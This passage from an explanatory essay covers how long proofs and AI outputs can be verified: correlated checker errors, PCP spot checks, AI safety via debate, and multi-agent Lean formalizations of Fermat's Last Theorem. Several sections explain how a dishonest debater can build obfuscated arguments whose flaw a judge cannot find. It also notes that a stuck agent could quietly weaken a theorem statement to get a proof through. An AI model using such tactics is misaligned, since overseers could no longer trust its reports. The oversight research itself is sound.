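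*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why organisations may rely on similar checkers anyway. In its economic model, verifying a task costs as much as a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper, and AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows. More and more work therefore counts as verified. If the checking system has the same weaknesses as the system that did the work, errors can accumulate while the share of verified work looks steady. Catalini and colleagues assume this effect without measuring it, but the experiments on shared errors make it plausible. In the formula, cheaper AI checks raise k but leave c unchanged.

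### Six similar checkers or six different ones

The formula also shows how much variety among checkers could help. Suppose six checkers examine each part. Each checker has a blind spot that hides 5% of the fatal errors, and it misses 30% of the rest. Checkers of the same kind share a blind spot, and the blind spots of different kinds are unrelated.

| Checkers for each part | Chance that all 500 parts are free of fatal errors |
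|---|---|
| Six of one kind | 17% |
| Three each of two kinds | 82% |
| Two each of three kinds | 92% |
| One each of six kinds | 95% |

Each checker in this table misses about a third of the errors on its own, and every row has the same number of readings. Most of the gain comes from adding a second kind of checker. For a project that has six similar checkers per part, replacing three of them with a different kind is far more useful than adding thirty more of the same kind.

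In practice the gain will be smaller, because different kinds of checker are never completely independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining different AI models gave less than half of the improvement in reliability expected if their errors were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that reviewers who share nothing still tend to miss the same hard cases. The fact that two models come from different developers is therefore weak evidence that they have different blind spots. A difference in method is probably better evidence, because a person who tests a lemma on small groups and a person who reads its proof will often fail on different lemmas.

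### When the formula asks for too much

So far we have counted every error as fatal, which the classification shows can be unrealistic. Let e = 0.07 instead be the probability of a serious error, fatal or not, and let f be the share of serious errors that are fatal. Then p = e × f × mᵏ. If one serious error in ten is fatal, four checkers per part are enough for 95%, and up to about 1.5% of the errors can be invisible. If only one in a hundred is fatal, two checkers are enough, and the limit on invisible errors rises to about 15%. A change in f can matter more than adding several checkers.

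The value of f is very hard to estimate. None of the classification's 34 noteworthy deviations was fatal, so f would probably be below about 8% if they were independent observations. But because the theorem is true, they count as only one observation. The value must also differ between pieces of work, and it would be higher for an argument with less margin for error than the classification had.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that errors in different parts are independent. Errors tend to cluster, for instance in the papers of one careless author. If fatal errors always came in groups of ten, p could be about ten times as high for the same confidence in the whole, because the same number of errors would spoil fewer projects. This dependence between parts helps, unlike the harmful dependence between checkers, but the two often have the same cause. A misunderstanding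 common to a whole field, like the Italian geometers' loose standard of proof, produces clusters of errors and also prevents the field's readers from seeing them.

The errors that matter most are false statements, and a second proof of each part helps catch them only if its author gets stuck and notices that something is wrong. A false statement has no valid proof, so if both proofs are completed, both must contain an error. We therefore can't assume that the two proofs fail independently. If they did, both would fail with probability p², so each would need a p of only about 0.01, and two checkers per proof would be enough, reducing the checking even further. It's better to treat the second proof as one more check, and a demanding one. If an author who sets out to prove a false statement fails to notice the problem one time in twenty, the second proof reduces the chance of missing the error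 by as much as about two and a half ordinary checkers would.

The AI-written programs give some idea of how much duplication helps when errors overlap. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three from their 48 programs vote. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 to 131, and the worst result fell from 10,469 failures for a single program to 419 for a group. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made. But nearly a third of the groups still failed some tests, almost all of them about 419, because at least two of their three members had the same fault.

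Later use can catch what checkers missed. If each use of a false result has a 1% chance of exposing it, only about 5% of false results survive 300 independent uses, so those uses also catch about as much as two and a half checkers would. Some errors are much harder to expose. One of the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had a fault that showed up in only 607 of the million tests. A thousand runs would have had a 54% chance of missing it. Knight and Leveson could recognise each failure because they had a trusted program to compare with, but people who use a new result rarely have anything like that.

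If the checkers leave an 80% chance that a theorem is true, and one false theorem in ten would survive as much use as this one has had, then its survival raises the chance to 98%. If the users share the experts' expectations, so that half of all false theorems would survive, the chance rises only to 89%. But many steps deep inside a long proof are never used outside it. Even if later work tested 400 of the 500 parts perfectly, each of the other 100 would still need five checkers, down from six.

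## Can an overseer judge a long argument by checking only parts of it?

If six people check each of 500 parts, they produce 3,000 readings, and an overseer may have time for only a small sample of the work. A small random sample will probably miss a single error, which can be enough to invalidate a proof. If one step in a 15,000-step proof is wrong, an overseer who checks 150 random steps has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 14,250 steps to have a 95% chance. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* points out that anyone can write a "proof" of a false statement with only one well-hidden error. The familiar proofs that 1 = 2 are examples.

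Sampling does better when errors are common. If 300 of the 15,000 steps were wrong, 150 random checks would find at least one of them 95% of the time. The classification was somewhere in between. If each of its 34 noteworthy deviations was on a separate page, a reader who checked 150 random pages and recognised every error would have had a 29% chance of finding one. Reading half the proof would almost certainly have turned up several, but the chance of finding all 34 would have been less than one in ten billion. A sample can show roughly how careful the authors were, but not that every step is right.

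### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

In the early 1990s computer scientists found a way round this problem for formal proofs. According to the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a somewhat longer format that a checker can test by reading a few random places. Arora explains in *How NP Got a New Definition* that the checker may need to read as few as three bits. Reading 300 bits cuts the chance of accepting a false theorem to about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, whatever proof the author submits.

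A simplified version shows how one error can spread. Each of the 15,000 steps gets a number, which is 0 if the step is right and nonzero if it is wrong. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 15,000 takes these values at x = 1, 2, …, 15,000. It is 0 everywhere if every step is right, but at no more than 14,999 points if any step is wrong. In a number system with a little over 1.5 million elements, a checker who looks up the polynomial's value at one random point will therefore see a nonzero value at least 99% of the time when a step is wrong.

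The author supplies the table of values and could cheat by filling it with zeros, so the checker needs further random tests to confirm that the table comes from a polynomial of the right kind and matches the proof. Arora describes a simple test for linear functions whose values are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The checker picks two random inputs, z and u, and tests whether f(z) + f(u) = f(z + u). If the table differs from every linear function in a share δ of its entries, the test fails with probability at least δ/2, so a few lookups can reveal a property of the whole table.

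Ordinary mathematical prose isn't in this form. Walter's closure claim was false, but the pages around it would have looked the same if it had been true. AI systems can now turn such prose into a formal proof, but the kernel of a proof assistant can then check every step, as it did for the classification, so there is no need to check only a sample.

A bigger obstacle for AI oversight is that much of the work depends on human judgement. For instance, a lawyer has to judge whether a contract clause is clear. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how, and notes that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box. The rewriting turns the rule behind each step into algebra, which can't be done for a lawyer's opinion because nobody has a formula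 for it.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recovers part of the theorem's benefit for work that can tolerate some mistakes. Suppose an AI system's conclusion rests on thousands of human judgements, which the system has predicted instead of asking anyone. If the conclusion would stay the same with up to a fraction ε of the predictions wrong, the overseer needs to check only about 1/ε predictions, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much certainty is required. With ε = 1%, 300 random checks would expose a wrong conclusion 95% of the time, because more than 1% of the predictions would have to be wrong. The full method is more complicated, since later questions can depend on earlier answers. The system must send short checksums of its record at the start, so that it can't alter the record after learning which entries the overseer wants to see.

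Checking only parts of an argument doesn't work if every judgement has to be right. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind can cover all such computations, because the overseer may have to check every answer. They suggest making tasks more tolerant of errors by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That should help with careless slips, but not when people tend to miss the same things.

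### Letting an opponent choose where to look

An overseer can also let someone else decide which part to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Each system is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose one system, Alice, defends a false conclusion with an argument of 16,384 steps. Alice has to state what the first half of the argument establishes. Either that claim is false, in which case the first half contains an error, or the second half does. Another system, Bob, picks the faulty half, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. After 14 halvings only one step is left, and the judge rules on it without having read the other 16,383.

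A small example, adapted from Irving and colleagues, shows what each side has to know. Alice wrongly counts 91 as prime and says that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100. She has to divide this total, and says that 15 of the primes are at most 50 and 11 are between 51 and 100. The judge checks that 15 + 11 = 26. Bob knows that the upper range contains only 10 primes, so he picks it. Alice divides her 11 into 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob picks the second range. After four more choices only the number 91 is left, and the judge only has to check that 91 = 7 × 13.

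At each division, the judge has to check that the parts cover the whole and lead to the claimed result. This check is as important as the last step, because if Alice could leave out a range of numbers, none of the remaining parts would contain her mistake.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. In their first test, the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. Debate needs some evidence that the debaters can't lie about, because debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin.

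Under ideal conditions, the judge has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong, and the judge looks up that output and the gate's two inputs. Naming a gate takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a computation with about a million gates. No other method could do much better, since the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

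These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the doubly-efficient debate theorem, which drops this assumption for the honest side. It guarantees that an honest debater can win with only slightly more work than carrying out the whole argument takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so in training a system to write contracts, for instance, a person would have to judge only a fixed number of sentences per contract.

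The theorem also assumes that there is a complete written argument that people could check step by step if they had the time, and that the debaters can work through all of it. The opponent therefore still has to read everything, even though the person does not. The honest debater also has to predict very accurately how a person would judge any step. The theorem treats human judgement as correct by definition, so it offers no protection if the judge is wrong about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judge errs on some questions.

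They do allow for people who disagree. Alice then predicts what share of people would approve a step, and if Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people. Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument, by an amount that depends on a number K. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K × ε. The number of human answers needed grows with K², so debate saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 128 for an argument of 16,384 steps. In an argument where every step matters, K can be close to the number of steps.

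A fixed number of judgements isn't necessarily a small one, either. With the constants in the 2023 paper, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to the disputed question even when K = 1. (The researchers' Lean version of the theorem uses different constants, and a more careful analysis could presumably reduce the number a great deal.)

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime number example, Bob could always tell which range Alice had miscounted. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that honest debaters often don't know which part of an argument is wrong. They had asked people to debate physics questions, such as ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and had improved the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to exploit them.

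Some dishonest debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections. Others made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules let the opponent question a "copy" of the debater from when it made the statement, which did not know what had been said since. A dishonest debater could also often construct an argument with a fatal error that was extremely hard to locate, and Barnes and Christiano found no fix for this. They call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, someone could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

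The dishonest debater can follow their recipe without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After ten such subclaims, a debater with a wrong answer can expect to have about five false statements to build on, each of which sounds like something an honest debater would say.

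A calculation can also show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime. It's easy to then find that 7 is a factor of 91, but nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A laptop can still show in a moment that RSA-2048 isn't prime.

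Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none from X upwards. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. He picks one to challenge, and Alice splits that range in the same way. Reaching a single number takes about a thousand halvings, and if Bob has to guess each time, he has practically no chance of ending on a factor. Alice's last statement will almost certainly be true, so the judge will rule in her favour.

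Bob could instead present his own argument, that the remainder test works and that RSA-2048 fails it. But Alice can reply, just as Bob did, that one of his steps must be wrong although she doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that the proof of a remainder test is much easier to check than a search for factors. In the physics debates, neither side's argument was obviously easier to check. The honest arguments were long too, and a mistake in any of many steps could undermine them. In one partly worked-out honest argument with around 30 claims, the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to rule correctly.

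Barnes and Christiano conclude that if neither side can find the flaw, we can trust an argument only if random spot checks would have a good chance of finding a flaw. The argument has to be short, or robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if many steps are wrong. Chen and colleagues set a very similar condition for doing without an opponent.

The doubly-efficient theorem avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step for Bob to check. For RSA-2048, she would have to go through more possible factors than any computer could list. This requirement rules out her argument, but it also gives up the main advantage of halving, which is that neither side has to spell out the parts nobody disputes.

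### Making the author find the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a debate in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, rather than find where her argument fails. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
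2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A random draw from Bob's new estimates shows whether the main claim would hold. Alice gains points if the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
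5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and the debate continues there.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice again gains or loses according to the direction of Bob's error.

Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. In fact it has two prime factors, so we can look just for the smaller one. Bob replies that exactly one range contains this factor and that the chance is 10% for each range, which fits his initial estimate that the number is almost certainly not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the best she can do is pick a range that probably doesn't contain it. If it doesn't, Bob's estimate for that range is off by ten percentage points. She divides that range into ten, and Bob says 1% for each. After six rounds his estimate is off by one in a million, and Alice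 has hardly anything to gain.

The same tactic also works against an honest Alice. If the number is prime, a dishonest Bob can give exactly the same estimates. Alice can correctly say that his estimate of the chance of a factor is too high in every range, but after six rounds it is again too high by only one in a million. To give honest authors a useful reward, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to assume that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being changed, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing.

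In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works. Overturning that majority would require reversing one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. The stability parameter ρ is therefore 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead depends on all q of its subclaims being true, ρ equals q, because small chances of error in the subclaims can add up.

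After d rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), and training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. If an argument has 16,384 steps, all of them necessary, ρ is 2 at each of its 14 halvings, so training needs on the order of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 debates. The method therefore removes the liar's advantage but takes about as much work as checking steps at random. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could be required to supply Lean proofs, which would leave the new protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

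When an argument isn't stable, Bob can still prevent a dishonest Alice from gaining much, but many sound arguments fail too. The main result is that a system trained to the right equilibrium will answer almost all questions correctly if honest answers have stable arguments that the systems can work through.

Nobody knows which practical questions have stable arguments, or whether a different protocol could work without stability. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for producing that strategy requires the true answers, so no one can run it, and training would have to find an equally good strategy some other way. The upper bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, though Bob might need to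 do much less.

The protocol also assumes that there is already a rule for deciding whether the main claim follows from a given set of true subclaims. When evidence is uncertain, finding this rule can be most of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues think debate may fail for safety research because no existing version of debate has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error.

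### When the person checking makes mistakes

Most of this theory idealises the human judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes gets a check wrong. Each passed check counts as evidence for the system's claim. The person accepts the claim once there is enough evidence, and rejects it after one failed check or when time runs out.

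One of their examples is a test of matrix multiplication. An AI system claims that A × B = C for three 10 × 10 matrices. Computing A × B directly takes 1,000 multiplications. Instead, a person can choose a random list r of ten zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 100 multiplications and some addition. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. After five such checks, a person who makes no mistakes will accept a wrong C at most about 3% of the time.

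More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. If the person gets each check right 98% of the time, a correct product passes all five checks at least 90% of the time, but it passes all 20 checks only 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which several small checks are reliable enough but one large check requiring the same total effort isn't. In their matrix example, five small checks meet the target and direct multiplication doesn't, but they assumed how demanding each task is rather than measuring it.

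Zhang and colleagues' guarantee against false claims holds whatever the AI system says, but only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. A person who follows up whatever looks suspicious can't know this chance, since the system's answers may draw attention away from the fault. They therefore require the person to make a randomly chosen check with some fixed probability in each round. If a schedule has J requirements and one conflict, a random check has a 1/J chance of finding it. With 15,000 requirements and a new random choice each time, finding the conflict 95% of the time would take about 45,000 checks, three times as many as going through the list once.

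The longer a proof is, the harder it is both to catch every error and to avoid false objections. If a reader wrongly objects to only one correct step in a thousand, they will raise about 15 false objections to a correct proof with 15,000 steps. Mathematicians ask the author about a doubtful step before rejecting anything, but a rule that rejects a proof after one failed check doesn't allow this.

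### Trials with people and AI judges

Ought's film-review trial showed how much can go wrong when each judge sees only one step. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, even an expert who could see the whole argument often couldn't find the false part.

In 2021, OpenAI researchers tried a divided task on a larger scale by training a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The system summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one was left. The people who trained it could judge each summary against the passage or summaries it was based on, without reading the book. Other people who had read the book then rated the final summaries. About 5% of these got 6 out of 7, which was roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% got at least 5. Many of the rest read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. A judge who sees only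 one passage can check whether its summary is accurate, but can't tell whether an event will matter 300 pages later.

Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, either an AI system or a person, argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. Zhang and colleagues summarise three such studies, from 2023 and 2024, with human and AI judges. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with two debaters. When both adviser and judge were people, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can show the judge what the adviser left out.

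The results from 2026 are mixed. The subtasks that Xu and colleagues gave to people helped with questions that split into independent pieces but not with detecting deception, so the way a task divides seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues had one AI model question another about hard science and general-knowledge questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its defences. These trials involved no people, so they can't show how often a human checker would have been misled. None of the experiments tested an argument nearly as long as the classification.

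### Could an opponent have found the classification's gaps?

The false statements in the classification would have been good targets for an opponent because they had short refutations. Naming PSL₂(49) would have refuted Walter's closure claim, and naming SL₂(5) would have refuted the false equation in the quasithin volumes. A judge could have confirmed either counterexample without knowing the other 15,000 pages.

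Finding the counterexamples was the harder part, and nobody seems to have had the job of looking for them. An AI system rewarded for refuting each lemma would have had a strong incentive to test it on familiar groups.

An opponent would probably have exposed the gap in Mason's unfinished manuscript even more easily. Under the rules of debate, Alice has to support any claim that Bob picks. In 1983, Bob could have picked the quasithin case and kept choosing subcases until Alice reached one for which Mason had written no proof. He wouldn't have needed to know a counterexample.

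The missing covers of M22 would have been a harder case. Until Mazet corrected the multiplier in 1979, an opponent who relied on the published value would have had no reason to object. After that, Bob could have pointed to the two missing covers, but Alice could have cited the old value, and they would have had to debate the difficult calculation itself. The judge could have settled the dispute only if Bob understood Mazet's correction well enough to defend it step by step.

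All these objections would have been correct, but the theorem was still true, so the outcome depends on exactly what is being debated. Bob deserves to win if the question is whether the published proof is valid, but if it is whether the list of groups is complete, Alice is right and could still lose. Irving and colleagues say that a debater who switches to a different argument should lose. This rule stops a liar from endlessly replacing refuted arguments, but it would also have stopped the group theorists from replacing a false lemma with a weaker one. A judge might then have rejected a true theorem because of an error that experts could repair with known methods.

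Honest mathematicians have also produced something like obfuscated arguments. Simpson couldn't say which step of Voevodsky and Kapranov's proof was wrong, and Conway and Wales couldn't find the false step in their one-page contradiction. These cases suggest that a flaw can be hard for experts to locate, even in a short argument.

In a prover-estimator debate, Simpson could have said that some step was wrong and given each step a small probability of being the wrong one. Voevodsky and Kapranov would have had trouble showing that any of his estimates was far off, and they would have gained little. That would have been the right result, because their proof was wrong. But a stubborn critic could have used the same strategy against a correct proof.

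In the abc dispute, Scholze and Stix have already pointed to one corollary, as a debate would require. Dividing the argument further wouldn't help, because the experts who would have to judge the disputed step don't agree on what it means.

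## What has to be coordinated when checking is divided?

In a debate, one side divides the argument and the judge checks at each step that the parts add up. When many people or AI agents work on different parts at the same time, neither job automatically belongs to anyone. Somebody has to:

- choose the division;
- fix each interface, so that the people on both sides of it work from the same exact statement;
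- record which parts somebody has proved and which somebody has only promised;
- notice parts that nobody is working on;
- pass on corrections, so that when a statement changes, somebody rechecks whatever relied on it.

Two of the classification's longest-lasting gaps came from neglecting these jobs. Group theorists treated Mason's unfinished quasithin manuscript as complete, and nobody updated the arguments that had used the old multiplier of M22 after it was corrected. Gorenstein kept track of the open cases largely on his own initiative. Recent formalization projects have given much of this work to software, and their records show which parts it does well.

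### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took eleven days to write a version of the proof in Lean, containing 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, states that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. People occasionally set priorities, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

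Several earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. Anthropic and DAPLab both credit the eventual success to Prove2Me, a platform that members of the lab helped build. The two accounts aren't independent, because Tianyi Peng, who started the Fermat project at Anthropic, is also one of the platform's designers.

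The Prove2Me platform divides work into cards, each of which holds one theorem statement and, once an agent has proved it, the proof. A dependency graph links each card to the cards that its proof relies on. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can post smaller statements as new cards and prove only that the original follows from them. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a proof-sketch. Other agents can then work on the new cards without reading the original. The platform marks the original as proved once all the cards it depends on are proved.

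The invented proof about n³ − n could work this way. One card would state the whole claim, a second that n³ − n is a multiple of 3, and a third that it is a multiple of 8. An agent could prove on the first day that the claim follows from the other two statements, before either had been proved. Lean would still reject a mismatch or a missing case, and the graph would show which statements still need a proof.

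Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so agents can rely on a card not to change. If a card is false, an agent can post a proof of its negation. In an earlier project on the platform, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and that version completed the branch.

Fixed statements don't stop two agents from writing incompatible versions of the same lemma, so a person who starts a project on Prove2Me can choose important lemmas as milestones, each with one official Lean statement that everybody is supposed to use. Agents are also told to search for an existing card before they post a new one.

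### Reviewing statements before proving them

A false card can waste days of work, because agents may build a whole branch on it before discovering that it can't be proved. In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, for example, an agent found a false statement at 10:10 a.m. By 12:54 p.m., the agents had corrected it and proved everything in that branch.

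The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, one passed a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof.

Later that day, an agent objected to a different lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer had cancelled a multiplication that can't be cancelled. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so two numbers with the same double needn't be equal. The false lemma relied on a similar step in a more complicated setting. Less than three hours before the objection, an agent working on something else had started to make the same kind of mistake but corrected itself. All the agents ran on the same model, so they may have shared a weakness, which can lead similar checkers to miss the same errors.

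Anthropic doesn't report how many statements the reviewers checked or how many false ones got through, so we can't estimate how often they missed an error. In this project the reviewers mainly saved time. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, so one that they missed would have delayed the work without making the final theorem less reliable.

### Misjudging what a part depends on

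The graph records the dependencies of a finished proof. For an open card, agents had to guess what the proof would need, and they sometimes guessed badly.

On the fourth day, one agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days. Another agent checked the estimate and found that the suggested proof needed Ribet's theorem, a major result that the project expected to take months. The lemma would have been much easier for the one type of curve that matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the card covered a broader class. In the classification, intermediate results that were stronger than necessary had given the proof some margin for error. Here the extra generality would have turned a small task into a very large one. The second agent noticed the problem because it knew about another part of the project, and somebody who had read only that card might well have accepted the estimate.

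Other estimates were far too high. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. A later step labelled "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. The agents had a complete list of open cards but still couldn't reliably tell how much work was left.

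The agents didn't always know how their own proof worked, either. Mazur had published two relevant arguments, in 1977 and 1978. About five hours after the agents finished this part, a person's comment prompted one of them to reread the cards and work out that they had followed the 1977 argument. Each step had a checked proof by then, but apparently nobody had kept track of the overall argument.

### Why "Proved" was not the end

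At 10:01 pm on 17 August, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. One agent told the project's readers that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had made 29,511 partial checks, compiling each proof separately and assuming the statements of the cards below it were correct.

Checks of this kind can all succeed even if the reasoning is circular. If the proof of card A relies on card B, and the proof of B relies on A, both proofs compile, but neither statement has been proved. The agents' plan for the recheck therefore included a test for loops in the graph.

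The next morning, the team recompiled every card outside the platform. A day later they built the whole proof as a single Lean project, with the build set to fail if the final theorem depended on an unproved statement or an extra axiom. They then ran two checking programs written by other people, one of which uses a separately written version of Lean's kernel. Everything passed. The separate checks had been enough, but the team could be sure of this only after checking the whole proof, which didn't require anyone to understand all of it.

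Keeping the cards separate stopped agents from disrupting one another, but it also led to duplication and meant that a change to something they all used had to be made in thousands of places. By Claude's own count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean and its main library, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repairs.

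### A thousand agents and a database

In November, a larger team repeated the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher to set priorities. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes) as the August team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

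One agent was the lead, instructed to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 were helpers. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and they submitted Lean files to a shared repository, where a program checked the files. Each agent had its own virtual machine. In earlier tests on a single shared machine, the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

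The team began with 60 exact statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 milestones. It also received the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved. The top level of the work had therefore been divided, and its interfaces fixed, before the run started. The August agents had to write all their statements below the final theorem themselves, so the team's run does not establish that better models no longer need elaborate coordination.

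Martin calls the repeat a toy experiment. It is good evidence that general-purpose tools can handle assignment and record-keeping, even for a thousand agents. It can't show whether the same team would have found a workable division on its own. Because the model was also newer, it can't show how much Prove2Me contributed in August either.

### Finding the parts along the way

*FormaTheoria*, the Tsinghua project on early parts of the classification, started with much less of a plan. People supplied three sources, and the system found the other twelve, which account for about two thirds of the pages it consulted. Whenever an agent needs a result that nobody has formalized, it stops and reports the omission, which might have gone unnoticed in an ordinary proof. The system then finds the source, formalizes the result and returns to the interrupted task.

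The completed part contains 30,298 definitions and theorems, connected by 186,187 dependencies (about six for each one), according to 韩. Most of this network is shallow. About 29% of the items don't depend on anything else in the project, and half are at most two steps from the bottom. But the longest chain has 458 links. Adding agents helps with the shallow part. In one test, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. But adding agents can't do much for a long chain in which each proof needs the one before it. A mistaken definition near the bottom of such a chain could also affect hundreds of later results.

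The sources didn't always agree on definitions. Sometimes two texts define the same object differently, and a short lemma proving the definitions equivalent solves the problem. The problem is harder when two texts use one name for different objects and a third text treats those objects as the same. Each of the first two texts may be correct, so a person who checked either one alone would find nothing wrong.

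The system gives these conflicts to a special agent that can see both sources and both Lean versions. The agent looks for the smallest repair that the sources support, and all existing work that relies on either version must still compile afterwards. Han reports that changes that could affect the whole project happen one at a time, even while other tasks run in parallel. If the agents can't find a justified repair, they pass the question to a person.

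Agents that write proofs aren't allowed to change existing statements. Before an agent starts, the system records a digital fingerprint of every statement in the project, and it rejects the agent's work if any fingerprint has changed. Otherwise an agent that was stuck on a theorem could weaken it, perhaps by accident, and then prove the weaker version.

The reviewers who compare each new Lean statement with its source don't see earlier reviews or the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. This should make them more independent, since people who see an answer first tend to become too confident in it. In one part of a book on the odd order theorem, the reviewers sent back 11 of the 14 sections the first time. In a pilot test of only ten translations, six were right without review, nine with review, and all ten when the reviewers had a checklist based on past mistakes.

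Damiano Testa, a member of the team, said in a March 2026 talk that finding the right lemmas and abstractions was still more of an art than an automated process. *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project* (Testa, 2026) is mainly about code that other people can build on. The Fermat agents have since written tens of thousands of lemma statements good enough to finish a proof. But they also produced 300 copies of one basic lemma, which suggests that Testa was right about reusable code.

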